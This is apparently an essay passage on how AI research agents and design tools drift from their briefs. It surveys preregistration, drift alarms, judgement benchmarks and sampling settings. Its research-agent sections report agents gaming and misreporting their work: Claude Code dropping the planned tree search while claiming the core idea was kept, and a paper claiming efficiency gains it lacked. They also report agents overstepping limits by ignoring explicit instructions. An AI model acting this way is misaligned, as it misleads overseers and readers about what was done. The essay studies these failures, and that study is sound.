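The two harms can also call for opposite advice about when to use an AI. In an experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that variety across the group fell when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed near its usual level when people had the ideas and the AI only refined them. Anyone worried about sameness might therefore use AI only for polishing. But heavy polishing made the bloggers unrecognisable, and a grammar edit reversed a student's argument. An author who cares most about her own meaning might prefer to take ideas from the AI and write every sentence herself.

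Outside experiments, people's writing styles don't all move in the same direction. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) compared the styles of 2,100 users of the chat platform Discord before and after ChatGPT's release. About 18% had moved towards a style typical of AI and 21% had moved away from it, while 41% had largely kept their own style. The study is observational and can't show which of them used AI.

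A writer's endorsement can settle whether her own story has drifted, but not whether stories in general have become too alike, because she sees only her own and each author may be right to like a hopeful ending. Someone responsible for the whole collection is better placed to judge that. An anthology editor who wanted forty different endings and received forty hopeful ones has lost the variety she wanted, even if all forty authors are pleased with their work.

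## When may a research agent change its question or method?

Good researchers change course when the evidence gives them a reason to. A chemist whose control sample reacts has to find out why, and may end up with a better question than the original. An AI agent that searches the literature, runs experiments and writes up the results needs the same freedom. But it can also change course because the planned experiment is slow or the code keeps crashing, and the finished paper may not show why it changed course.

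### Changing the plan in the open

Many scientists deal with this problem through preregistration. Before seeing any results, they write down their hypothesis, method and planned analysis, and deposit a dated copy that they can't alter. They can still depart from the plan if they report what they changed, why, and whether they had already seen results. For example, if a supplier stops making a chemical halfway through a study, the team can use a substitute and report the change.

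The timing matters because a hypothesis chosen to fit the results looks better supported than it is. Suppose an agent tests 20 possible effects, none of them real, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks like a discovery is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An agent that runs 20 tests and finds one effect could write its paper as if it had predicted that effect from the start, and readers would think the risk of a false positive was 5%. Forming a hypothesis after seeing the data is a normal part of discovery, and the hypothesis may be true. The harm comes from hiding the other 19 tests, because readers who knew about them could ask for a stricter threshold or fresh data.

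For *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) built a system in which an AI agent picks its own research question, ran a pilot, then froze the system and preregistered four more runs. After seeing the results of three of these, Fujimura decided to count the pilot as well. The paper reports this as a deviation from the preregistration, so a sceptical reader can leave out the pilot and judge the four preregistered runs alone.

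The agent itself works under similar rules. Before running an experiment, it commits its plan to a permanent record, and it marks each claim as exploratory or not. A reviewer model from another company then reruns the study and checks that the plans came before the results. This record can show what changed and when, but someone still has to decide whether the change was good.

### When the planned method is too slow

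In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents try to turn four machine learning ideas into finished papers with as little human help as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments. These models are now old. One attempt produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors. The other three failed, and all showed what Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift. When an agent hits a technical obstacle, it switches to a simpler, more familiar method, sometimes several times, until the code works but no longer contains the idea it was meant to test.

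One of the failures concerned planning with a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the result of each action. For example, a robot crossing ice beside a pit might slide left or right when it steps north. If the model predicts only an average outcome, the planner may treat the edge of the pit as safe. The proposal was to represent the different possible outcomes, search through them as a tree, and train the world model and the search together, so that the model would become most accurate in the situations that matter most for planning.

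The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training code sent them in batches. After an hour the run had completed less than 1% of its steps, and it kept hitting the cloud service's time limits. Claude Code then rewrote the training script to use an actor-critic method, a standard technique in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. This removed the tree search. Claude Code called the new version "vastly more efficient" and said it preserved the project's core idea of joint training.

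That description was partly true, since some joint training did survive. Experts had also warned Trehan and Chopra that the original method would be expensive and hard to build, so dropping it could have been reasonable. But the study was meant to test whether tree search helps in this kind of world model, and no result from the new code could answer that. The plan set a search depth of 50,000, which Trehan and Chopra say added computation without scientific value. Reducing the depth might have been enough, and would have kept the original idea.

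The system's own evaluation agent noticed the switch. It judged the change "pragmatic and technically sound", but called the method's name a "misnomer" and asked for the change to be documented. Documenting it would have made the paper honest, but the experiment would still have been uninformative, because both the new method and the baseline avoided almost every catastrophe in the test environment, so there was no difference to measure.

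In another of the failed attempts, which used the card game Hanabi, the only acknowledgement that the model had cut corners was a comment in its code describing the program as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton", meaning a bare minimum version. A reader of the finished paper would be unlikely to see the comment.

Sometimes an agent's paper still describes the original plan after the work has changed. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) discusses two cases from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. In one, the goal was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. The new method increased both accuracy and computation, but the paper reported "improved training efficiency" based on the higher accuracy. In the other, the plan was to test several settings of a validation procedure.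 Later revisions of the code effectively tested only one, but the paper still described the broader test.

A reviewing agent may not catch this. Rasheed and colleagues note that it often works from the same record as the writing agent, so it checks the paper for internal consistency but not against the original goal. They recommend storing each requirement in a form that a program can compare with the code and results. For the world-model study, one requirement would be that training passes through a tree search, and Claude Code's rewrite would have failed that check.

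Trehan and Chopra tried only four ideas and identified the failures by reading the logs, so their case studies can't establish how common implementation drift is. They also changed several things between attempts, including preparing backup hypotheses and separating the writing of code from its execution, so they can't tell which changes helped.

### Two unpublished papers and six days

An agent can also stick with a failing approach for too long. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't public yet and its authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

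Kirgis and colleagues took a research question from each of two papers. The first was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The second was how to build a detector that warns when data have shifted, for a type of model that makes predictions from tables. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for experiments. It ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every engineering problem by itself. The authors still rejected both of its papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6.

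The agents ignored several explicit instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. Only one agent used the paid review available to each. Pilot runs had shown that agents settled on an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues added rules about how long to explore. The agents acknowledged these rules and later ignored them. In the personas study, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods but stopped after five hours, after getting some positive results from the first.

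Once the agents had settled on a direction, they didn't reconsider it. In the detector study, the agent tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then changed the question from how to build a detector to whether one could exist, and wrote a paper arguing that it couldn't. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap". In its final self-review, the agent had raised much the same objection, that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", but it submitted the paper anyway.

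In fifteen rounds of revision, none of the self-reviews recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again by giving the original question to a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

These failures came from poor choices of direction, not dishonesty. The agents disclosed their changes of direction, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden experiments or misreported data to support a more attractive conclusion. In the personas study, the agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method and revised its paper when the result overturned the main claim.

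The assignment may have contributed. It required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed the detector agent towards a negative result. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. These biases could have lowered the scores, but they don't explain the broken page limits or the unused time. The researchers disagree about whether the underlying problem is creativity, judgement or a tendency to get stuck on an early idea.

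Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. This agent managed its budget badly in a different way. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. However, it found a real dataset that had shifted over time, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

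Stronger models have come out since. The team plans follow-ups with models including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and says in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it will repeat the evaluations regularly. Fujimura's five runs used a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and all produced complete papers that AI reviewers rated at or near workshop standard. Those runs were an easier test, because the agent could choose questions that suited its methods and the answers weren't graded by an expert who had spent months on the same question.

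### An alarm for queries that stray

One proposed safeguard watches whether an agent is still asking about its original question. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, suggest comparing each search or experiment $q_t$ with the original question $Q$ and raising a flag when the two are too dissimilar:

$$\text{sim}(q_t, Q) < \delta_{\text{drift}}$$

Wang and colleagues don't specify a threshold or a measure of similarity, though embeddings would be an obvious choice. Their example is an agent that starts with the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and ends up studying benchmarks for prompt writing. Each step looks sensible, but together the steps abandon the question. Because $Q$ stays fixed, the alarm could detect this gradual change. The proposal comes from a position paper, and they haven't tested it.

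An alarm that flags queries unlike the original question would flag some good research. Suppose an agent is measuring the water content of mineral inclusions in a rock. It notices higher readings whenever the sample sits in a certain resin, so it searches for whether that resin gives off hydrogen in a vacuum. The query has little in common with the original question, but the agent can't trust its measurements without an answer. Routine work could also set off the alarm. Claude Opus 4.8 had to fix rented computers that kept crashing because of a missing directory, and a search for that error would have nothing to do with its research topic, detecting shifts in data.

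The alarm would also miss an agent that abandons its method but stays on topic. Suppose the plan is to measure 200 inclusions, but the instrument is slow, so the agent measures five and fills in the other 195 from a published average. The alarm doesn't go off because all the agent's queries are still about water in mineral inclusions. It would probably have missed the change in the world-model study too, where Claude Code removed the tree search from a script called "train_s_dts.py" ("dts" stands for differentiable tree search) and left the name unchanged. The detector agent's new question, whether a detector could exist, also uses nearly the same words as the old one.

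Lowering the threshold would prevent some of the false alarms about the resin, but it wouldn't make the misses easier to catch, because topic similarity doesn't measure whether the work can still answer the question.

Wang and colleagues don't intend the alarm to be final. In their design, an inner loop regularly reminds the agent of its original question and flags stray queries. If this fails several times in a row to bring the agent back, an outer loop assesses whether to change the question. The agent must then justify the new question with evidence and get explicit confirmation before adopting it. The resin query could be approved this way, but only after the inner loop had repeatedly tried to pull the agent back. The hollowed-out method would never reach the outer loop, because it never sets off the alarm.

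The same paper says that agents operating computers may switch to an easier goal when the proper commands fail, which is closer to implementation drift. Wang and colleagues want the agent to justify the switch against the original specification. Applied to research, that rule would mean checking any change to the method after a failure, even if the wording stayed similar.

A justification can also look better than it is. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 decisions about the direction of AI research, such as which bottleneck to attack or which topic would grow fastest. The agents could consult only papers from before a cutoff date, and the researchers compared the agents' answers with what happened afterwards. Agents that followed a research procedure tied their decisions to evidence better than a simpler system that retrieved papers and answered from them. But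 their decisions matched later developments only slightly better than those of language models used on their own, and not on every type of task.

Tian and colleagues audited the answers and found that agents could cite relevant evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, an agent might collect good papers showing that retrieval is a bottleneck, then recommend work on something those papers don't support. A reviewer who checked only that the citations were real and on topic would approve the recommendation. Adding task-specific checks between the evidence and the decision reduced this drift and brought the decisions closer to what researchers went on to do. That is an imperfect measure of a good decision, because a field can neglect a good direction for years.

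### Who can judge a change of direction?

An outer loop needs a judge who can tell a promising new question from an excuse. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints. The agents gave them all similar weight. One lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

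*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement directly, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance. The margin of error is about 10 points, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of skill. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't guarantee good judgement of research proposals.

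The researchers also found the task hard. At first their preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements with a partner and kept only the preferences the researchers were strongly confident in. It reached an estimated 77% for the final benchmark, which includes only compared pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Many real decisions about changing direction would be closer than that, so the benchmark would have excluded them.

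Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging same-question pairs give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the question as set. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure, but a judge that does this would tend to reject a proposal for improving on the question, so it would be unsuitable for assessing an agent that had discovered the problem with the resin.

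*TASTE* measures agreement with people's opinions of proposals, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also argued that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to judge the proposals. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each one, and noted that Fable 5 apparently used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might improve both sets of judgements.

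An agent also has to come up with a good alternative before anyone can approve it. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), human reviewers scored AI agents' proposals alongside papers from 2026 without knowing which was which, and the proposals scored lower on most measures. The comparison is demanding because the human ideas had already made it into papers.

The person responsible for the research could judge every change, but an agent working overnight would have to keep waking them. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried recording one researcher's taste so that the agents could consult the record instead. Their agents studied how to train a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles, especially when there are more than it met in training. An earlier version of the system kept making small refinements to its best design.

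The record, called kkanbu, stores the researcher's values, opinions and patterns of reasoning as a network of statements. It returns answers in the researcher's voice, with a confidence score. The agents consulted it at four points, including when they chose the next experiment. Zhang and colleagues ran the same system with and without kkanbu across eleven lines of research.

In both versions, the agents filled in an "experiment card" before each experiment, writing down what they expected and what result would prove them wrong. They couldn't edit either entry once the experiment had run, so they couldn't rewrite a failed prediction to match the outcome. Both versions also had a list of what the agents could change, which included the rewards, the controller's settings and many other details. The robot's sensors, the number of obstacles in training and the final test stayed fixed. Another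 agent checked the code against this list before every run.

Neither version went back to refining its best design, and both disproved about three quarters of their own hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues credit the cards and the rest of the shared structure, but the controlled comparison varied only kkanbu, so it can't show which part of that structure was responsible. A high rate of failed predictions suggests that the agents took risks, though it doesn't show that the questions were worth asking.

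The recorded taste changed what the agents explored without clearly improving their scores. The agents without kkanbu produced the best trained controller. Only the agents with kkanbu explored ways to adapt the robot's behaviour during use without retraining the controller, and these methods gave the highest score for a fixed controller. They also applied lessons from one line of research to others, while the agents without kkanbu kept relearning them. This is a single comparison based on one person's taste, in a field where a simulator can score every design.

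A list of fixed and changeable items would have helped in the world-model study. If tree search had been listed as fixed, Claude Code could still have repaired the batching or reduced the search depth, but it would have had to stop and ask before removing the search. The list is less useful when a discovery shows that one of the fixed items was a mistake, such as a rule that every mineral sample must be set in the same resin. The researcher then has to decide what to do, and a record of their taste may not be a safe substitute. If the discovery makes them care about a different question, agents that follow the record will keep acting on the researcher's old intent until someone updates it.

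## When does a designer's reframing lose the brief?

Writing down which items are fixed is harder in design than in the world-model study, because designers often work out what the problem is by trying solutions. By the time they finish, the original brief may no longer describe the problem they solved, so it can be a poor standard for judging whether the work has drifted.

### Nine designers and a litter bin

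Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, asked nine industrial designers with five to twenty years' experience to think aloud while designing a litter system for a new Dutch train. Each had two and a half hours. Kruger and Cross (2006) reprint the brief in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*. The designer acts as a consultant to a maker of plastic bins, and the task is to produce a better concept than the existing bin and emptying device, with sketches, materials and a cost estimate.

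After 26 minutes, Designer 3 thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor of the train, and asked whether that would fall outside the assignment. Then he realised that the train's toilets were already a kind of litter system, and was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the rails. He decided to change that too, began sketching a container that would suck in and compress all the litter, and asked to discuss his reading of the brief with the railway.

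Designer 4's task grew and then shrank. He noticed that the brief said "litter system" and took this to mean that he also had to deal with how the litter left the train. Later he kept the existing emptying method, and he dropped an idea for building the bin into a seat because time was short.

Dorst and Cross describe this way of working as the co-evolution of problem and solution. A designer finds some structure in the problem $P$, uses it to shape part of a solution $S$, develops that part, and then sees the problem differently:

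$$P_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow P_{t+2}$$

For example, the designers learned that newspapers made up 40% of the litter in the bins, that cleaners disliked collecting them and that the railway was considering recycling. From these facts they got the idea of keeping newspapers out of the bins, and they redefined the problem around it. All nine designers thought the idea was original, but all 21 students given the same assignment in earlier research had also come up with it. A designer's feeling of having made a creative leap is therefore weak evidence that they made one.

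Co-evolution also happens outside the laboratory. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found that it occurred regularly in a design team's work and that the team leader often started it. Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026), in *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, argue that ChatGPT doesn't fully suit this process, because a prompt requires designers to state what they want while they are still working out the problem. They base this argument on earlier research. Their own experiment, in which 35 students produced 214 concepts with and without ChatGPT, linked the tool to faster work and less mental engagement.

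To judge the train designs, five design teachers looked at slides of each concept for 15 seconds at a time. They scored creativity and four other qualities from 1 to 10, then gave a separate overall score.

| Designer | Creativity | Ergonomics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Designers 3 and 4, who both changed the task as they went, got the two highest overall scores. Designer 8 came second for creativity and last overall. The correlation between creativity and overall quality was 0.32 across all nine designs, but excluding Designer 8's raises it to 0.8.

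Kruger and Cross found a similar tension in the same sessions. Three designers focused on generating solutions and were willing to reframe the problem to fit those solutions. They averaged 5.9 for creativity and 4.6 overall, compared with 5.1 and 5.2 for three designers who focused on defining the problem. Groups of three are too small to support a general rule, and the solution-focused group also included the least creative design.

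Neither the railway nor the bin maker scored the designs, so the study can't show which changes the client would have endorsed.

### Staying too close to an example

A designer can also fail by changing too little. Design fixation means unintentionally conforming to an existing idea and so exploring fewer alternatives. Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design* recounts that designers in the original study copied an example even when they knew its flaws. It argues that an AI tool's first image now serves as the example, and that designers often don't notice they have decided to follow it.

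Hiding every example would tend to lower the quality of the work, though. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reviews research on design contests and reports that entrants who can see the leading submissions produce better work on average, but much less original work, than entrants who can't.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), 60 people with some experience of visual design spent 20 minutes sketching avatars for a chatbot. The brief included an example with 14 distinctive features, and raters counted how many of these turned up in each sketch. Twenty participants had no help, twenty had Google's image search and twenty had the image generator Midjourney V4. The researchers' statistical model puts the baseline at −0.71 and adds 0.27 for image search or 0.32 for Midjourney. The function $\Phi$ converts these scores into proportions, which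 gives the number of copied features in a typical sketch:

$$14\,\Phi(-0.71) \approx 3.3, \qquad 14\,\Phi(-0.44) \approx 4.6, \qquad 14\,\Phi(-0.39) \approx 4.9$$

Midjourney users copied about 1.5 more features than people working unaided, but only about 0.25 more than people using image search, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that looking at pictures increases fixation than that AI is worse than a search engine. It also used a version of Midjourney that is now old.

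In *Stimulating or constraining creativity?* (Lin and Xie, 2026), 41 product design students came up with ideas for chairs, first unaided, then with image search, and finally with the AI app Doubao. Their ideas were better with the first two methods, although they found the AI more supportive. However, because they used the AI last, they may have been running out of ideas by then.

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports contrary results. In one of its experiments, 120 professional designers made advertisements for a farm product. Those who used Midjourney V6.1 at the ideas stage tried about twice as many ideas, and experts rated their early designs 2.7 points higher for novelty and 2.3 points higher for relevance on a seven-point scale. The researchers conclude that AI reduced fixation. But the experts may have been comparing polished AI images with rough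 sketches. For designers who used AI only at the ideas stage, the lead shrank to roughly 1.6 points for novelty and 1.0 for relevance in the finished work. Using AI only to finish a design brought no significant improvement and took about 15 minutes longer.

The kind of AI may matter as well. Among the 120 participants in *Generative AI configurations across creative phases*, those who developed ideas with a text-based AI scored 1.24 standard deviations higher than those who used an image generator. The score combined how many ideas they had with how varied and original the ideas were. Everyone in that comparison used AI, so it doesn't show whether either tool is better than working without AI.

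These experiments don't support a general claim that AI increases fixation. They also measured different things. The avatar study counted features copied from an example, while the others inferred fixation or its absence from the range and novelty of ideas.

More novel work doesn't necessarily serve the client better. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 36 people designed social media advertisements for a research group, once with ChatGPT's image generator and once without AI. Five members of the group rated the 105 advertisements without knowing which were made with AI. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI-assisted ones 0.8 points more creative and 1.3 points more unconventional. Their ratings of how well the advertisements would perform and how well they represented the group did not differ significantly.

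### Searching for a better assumption

A designer can leave room for reframing without losing the brief by separating requirements from assumptions. Requirements are the results a design must achieve, whatever form it takes, while assumptions about that form can change. In the train example, passengers need somewhere to put their rubbish, but it doesn't have to be a bin. A designer who treats the bin as a requirement is more likely to fixate on it. Harmful drift becomes possible if the designer treats the need itself as an assumption.

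In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani build this distinction into a procedure for language models. For a problem $P$, with requirements $H$ that can't change and rules or assumptions $R$ that can, the permitted solutions are

$$S(P,H,R) = \{\, s : s \text{ addresses } P \text{ and satisfies both } H \text{ and } R \,\}$$

The procedure has three modes, based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. The transformational mode searches over changed assumptions:

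1. Propose alternative sets of assumptions, $R'$, and leave $H$ alone.
2. Reject any $R'$ that changes the original task, removes its main difficulty or fails to open up meaningfully different solutions.
3. Generate solutions that satisfy $H$ and the new $R'$.

Without the second step, a model asked to reduce traffic jams on a one-lane bridge could cheat by assuming that the bridge had two lanes.

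Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani tested the procedure with GPT-4o, an older model, on three open-ended tasks. Ten PhD students rated the results, and the creativity score was the average of novelty and usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1. For managing traffic on a one-lane bridge, the transformational mode scored 0.68, against 0.65 for the next best method using the same model. For cutting peak electricity demand, it scored 0.62 against 0.56. On the third task, increasing contact between social groups, it scored 0.55 and two other methods scored 0.56. The differences are small, given only ten outputs per method on each task. The score also leaves out feasibility, so a high figure doesn't show that a solution would work.

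The transformational mode came sixth of seven methods on 100 scientific hypothesis-generation tasks using the small model Qwen3-14B, winning 17.3% of its comparisons. The exploratory mode, which keeps $R$ fixed, came first with 32.7%. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani suggest that changing assumptions works best when a task has few constraints and a clear goal. The constraints in the hypothesis tasks left less room for new assumptions to work.

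They also found that the model could choose a meaningful new assumption and then fail to carry its consequences into the final answer. In selected failures, making the model spell out one consequence improved its average rank from 7 to 2.5. A designer who changes an assumption likewise has to work out what else must change.

### A quieter alarm for a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital asks for quieter bedside monitor alarms because patients can't sleep. After several rounds, the AI suggests removing the loudspeakers and alerting nurses through a vibrating wristband. The designer and the ward manager go through the brief together.

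| Item | Kind | With the wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms don't wake patients | Requirement | Survives, because the ward stays quiet |
| A nurse notices every emergency within ten seconds | Requirement | Survives if tests show that nurses reliably feel the vibration |
| The nurse knows which patient is in danger | Requirement | Survives if the band displays the bed number |
| The alarm is a sound in the room | Assumption | Changed |

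The wristband departs a long way from the words "quieter alarm", but it could still be what the hospital needs. The AI could instead have kept the loudspeakers and turned them down a little in each round until nurses at the far end of the ward couldn't hear them. That design would fit the wording better and keep the assumption about sound, but it would not meet the second requirement.

The new assumption also means that the alarm reaches only the nurse wearing the wristband. If that nurse is holding up a patient who has fainted, a colleague two beds away who would have heard a loudspeaker gets no signal. The design needs a further rule, such as alerting a second nurse if the first doesn't respond.

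### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The ward manager might not have listed "a colleague can step in" as a requirement, because the loudspeakers had always made it possible. She may realise it is a requirement only when colleagues can't step in during a trial of the wristband. Then the hospital's hygiene team might object that staff mustn't wear anything below the elbow. That would rule out the wristband, but the designer could keep the silent alert by moving the device to a clip on the uniform.

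Something similar happened in the advertising experiment. The brief required every advertisement to include certain text, but didn't require the text to be legible. In the comments that Fu and colleagues collected, clients repeatedly complained about illegible text in the AI-assisted designs.

A client could just as well make the opposite discovery, that a stated requirement was only an assumption. The client with weak knees listed an armchair as a requirement and might not have realized it was an assumption until they saw the rail.

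Any list of requirements is therefore provisional. It is safer to treat an unclassified item as fixed until somebody has asked about it, but asking about every detail would be so inconvenient that the designer would fall back into fixation. Quick mock-ups make the questions easier to answer. The designer could show the manager one version without a bed number and another without a backup nurse, and ask what would go wrong with each.

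The nurse's answers still depend on what the mock-up shows her. She might approve a picture of a sleek wristband on a calm ward without realizing that nobody else would hear the alarm. To find that out safely, the hospital would have to stage an emergency with an actor as the patient and the nurse already busy with her hands.

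## Can a setting control how far the AI departs?

Asking about every change takes time, so some tools have a divergence setting, which lets people decide in advance how much freedom the AI has. It can be a slider, a choice of mode or a number that a programmer sends with each request. Depending on the tool, the setting changes how randomly a model picks its words, how much of an image it redraws, or where it looks for ideas.

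### What temperature changes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A number called the temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the memorial writer's story has reached its last line, "The morning was", and the model is choosing between three words.

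| Next word | Score | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| grey | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| soundless | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

If the AI wrote this line twelve times, it would choose "bright" about ten times at a temperature of 0.5, eight times at 1 and six times at 2. The ranking of the possible words never changes. If the writer lowered the temperature to stop the story straying, the cheerful ending she doesn't want would become more common. Lowering it would help only if "grey" already had the highest score. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs sounded more hopeful than people's own, so the model's highest-scoring word may well be the wrong one for an elegy.

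A high temperature makes text less coherent. If a paragraph contained twenty independent choices like this one, the chance of at least one lowest-scoring word would be 27% at a temperature of 0.5, 85% at 1 and 98% at 2. Some of those words would be fresh and others would make no sense, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Because the model continues from whatever it has written, one odd word can pull the following sentences off course. Unusual words also don't amount to a new idea, since the AI could use them to tell the same smuggler story.

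Programmers often combine temperature with a cut-off that removes the least likely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$ and a temperature of 1, "bright" and "grey" together reach 0.91, so "soundless" is removed. At a temperature of 2 they reach only 0.81, so all three words are kept.

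Min-p instead compares each token with the most likely one, here "bright". Set to 0.2, it removes any token less than a fifth as likely as "bright". In this example, it keeps the same tokens as top-p at temperatures of 1 and 2, but at 0.5 it also removes "grey", which top-p keeps. None of these cut-offs can remove "bright", because they all remove the least likely tokens first.

### Fewer models accept these controls

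By late 2026, programmers could no longer adjust the temperature on many leading models. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and it plans to reject requests that include them in future generations. In *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google still tells developers to remove them. Claude Opus 4.8, like Opus 4.7, returns an error if a request sets any of the three to a non-default value, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). Moonshot AI has set fixed values for temperature and top-p in Kimi K2.6.

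Some models still have these controls. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows only the default of 1. A November entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) implies that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accepts changes, since it warns that text generated with non-default values might lack the company's watermark. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can also choose how to sample from it.

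Before Google withdrew the controls, it had advised against using them. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* explains that earlier models often benefited from tuning temperature to control "creativity versus determinism", but that Gemini 3's reasoning works best at the default of 1. Lower values could make the model loop or perform worse. Someone who lowered the temperature to hold the model to a brief might therefore have got worse work that followed the brief no more closely.

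In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum, a programmer complains that at the default temperature the model changed a lot of code without being asked and removed logs. One complaint isn't enough evidence that temperature was the cause. Google also reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the temperature setting, makes fewer unwanted edits. This suggests that a developer can reduce unrequested changes by other means, though the evidence is Google's description of its own model.

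On many newer models, the main adjustable control is how much they reason before answering. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes the model's effort setting as the control for thinking depth, latency and cost. More thinking might help a model remember a commitment or find a cleverer way around it, so the effort setting doesn't specify how far the model may depart. For more predictable output, Google recommends writing explicit rules for the task into the system instruction. Unlike a temperature setting, a written rule can specify what must be kept.

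### Redrawing an image

Image generators can offer a strength setting when they make one picture from another. In a typical diffusion model, the software adds random noise to the original picture, and the model then removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The strength determines how much noise the software adds. At 0 the original comes back unchanged, and at 1 almost nothing of it is left to guide the result. If the full process takes 50 steps, the model typically runs only the last 15 at a strength of 0.3.

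A strength setting limits departure more directly than temperature does, because the model starts from the existing work. But the same strength applies to the whole picture. A designer who redraws the armchair at low strength would probably keep its general shape and colours, but the seat could come out slightly lower. At high strength, the seat might stay at a good height while everything else changed. A mask, which marks the area the model may redraw, lets the designer protect the seat separately.

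### Exploring and refining

Some products offer named modes instead of a numeric setting. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had "creative", "balanced" and "precise" styles. A company can use a different prompt, temperature or model for each mode, so users can't tell from the label alone what will change.

Modes can also match what people are trying to do. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between improving one output and exploring many possibilities. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment by Karimi and colleagues with a drawing tool. A low-novelty mode helped designers add finishing details, while a high-novelty mode was more useful for transforming a drawing or adding new features.

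Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, built a system called HAICo around this distinction to reduce design fixation. In Divergent mode, HAICo shows a grid of ideas drawn from distant subjects, such as mythology, historical events and internet memes, before it makes a finished image. In Convergent mode, the user picks an image and describes a change. HAICo turns the request into named features, each with a menu of options, and the user chooses from the menus before HAICo draws a new version.

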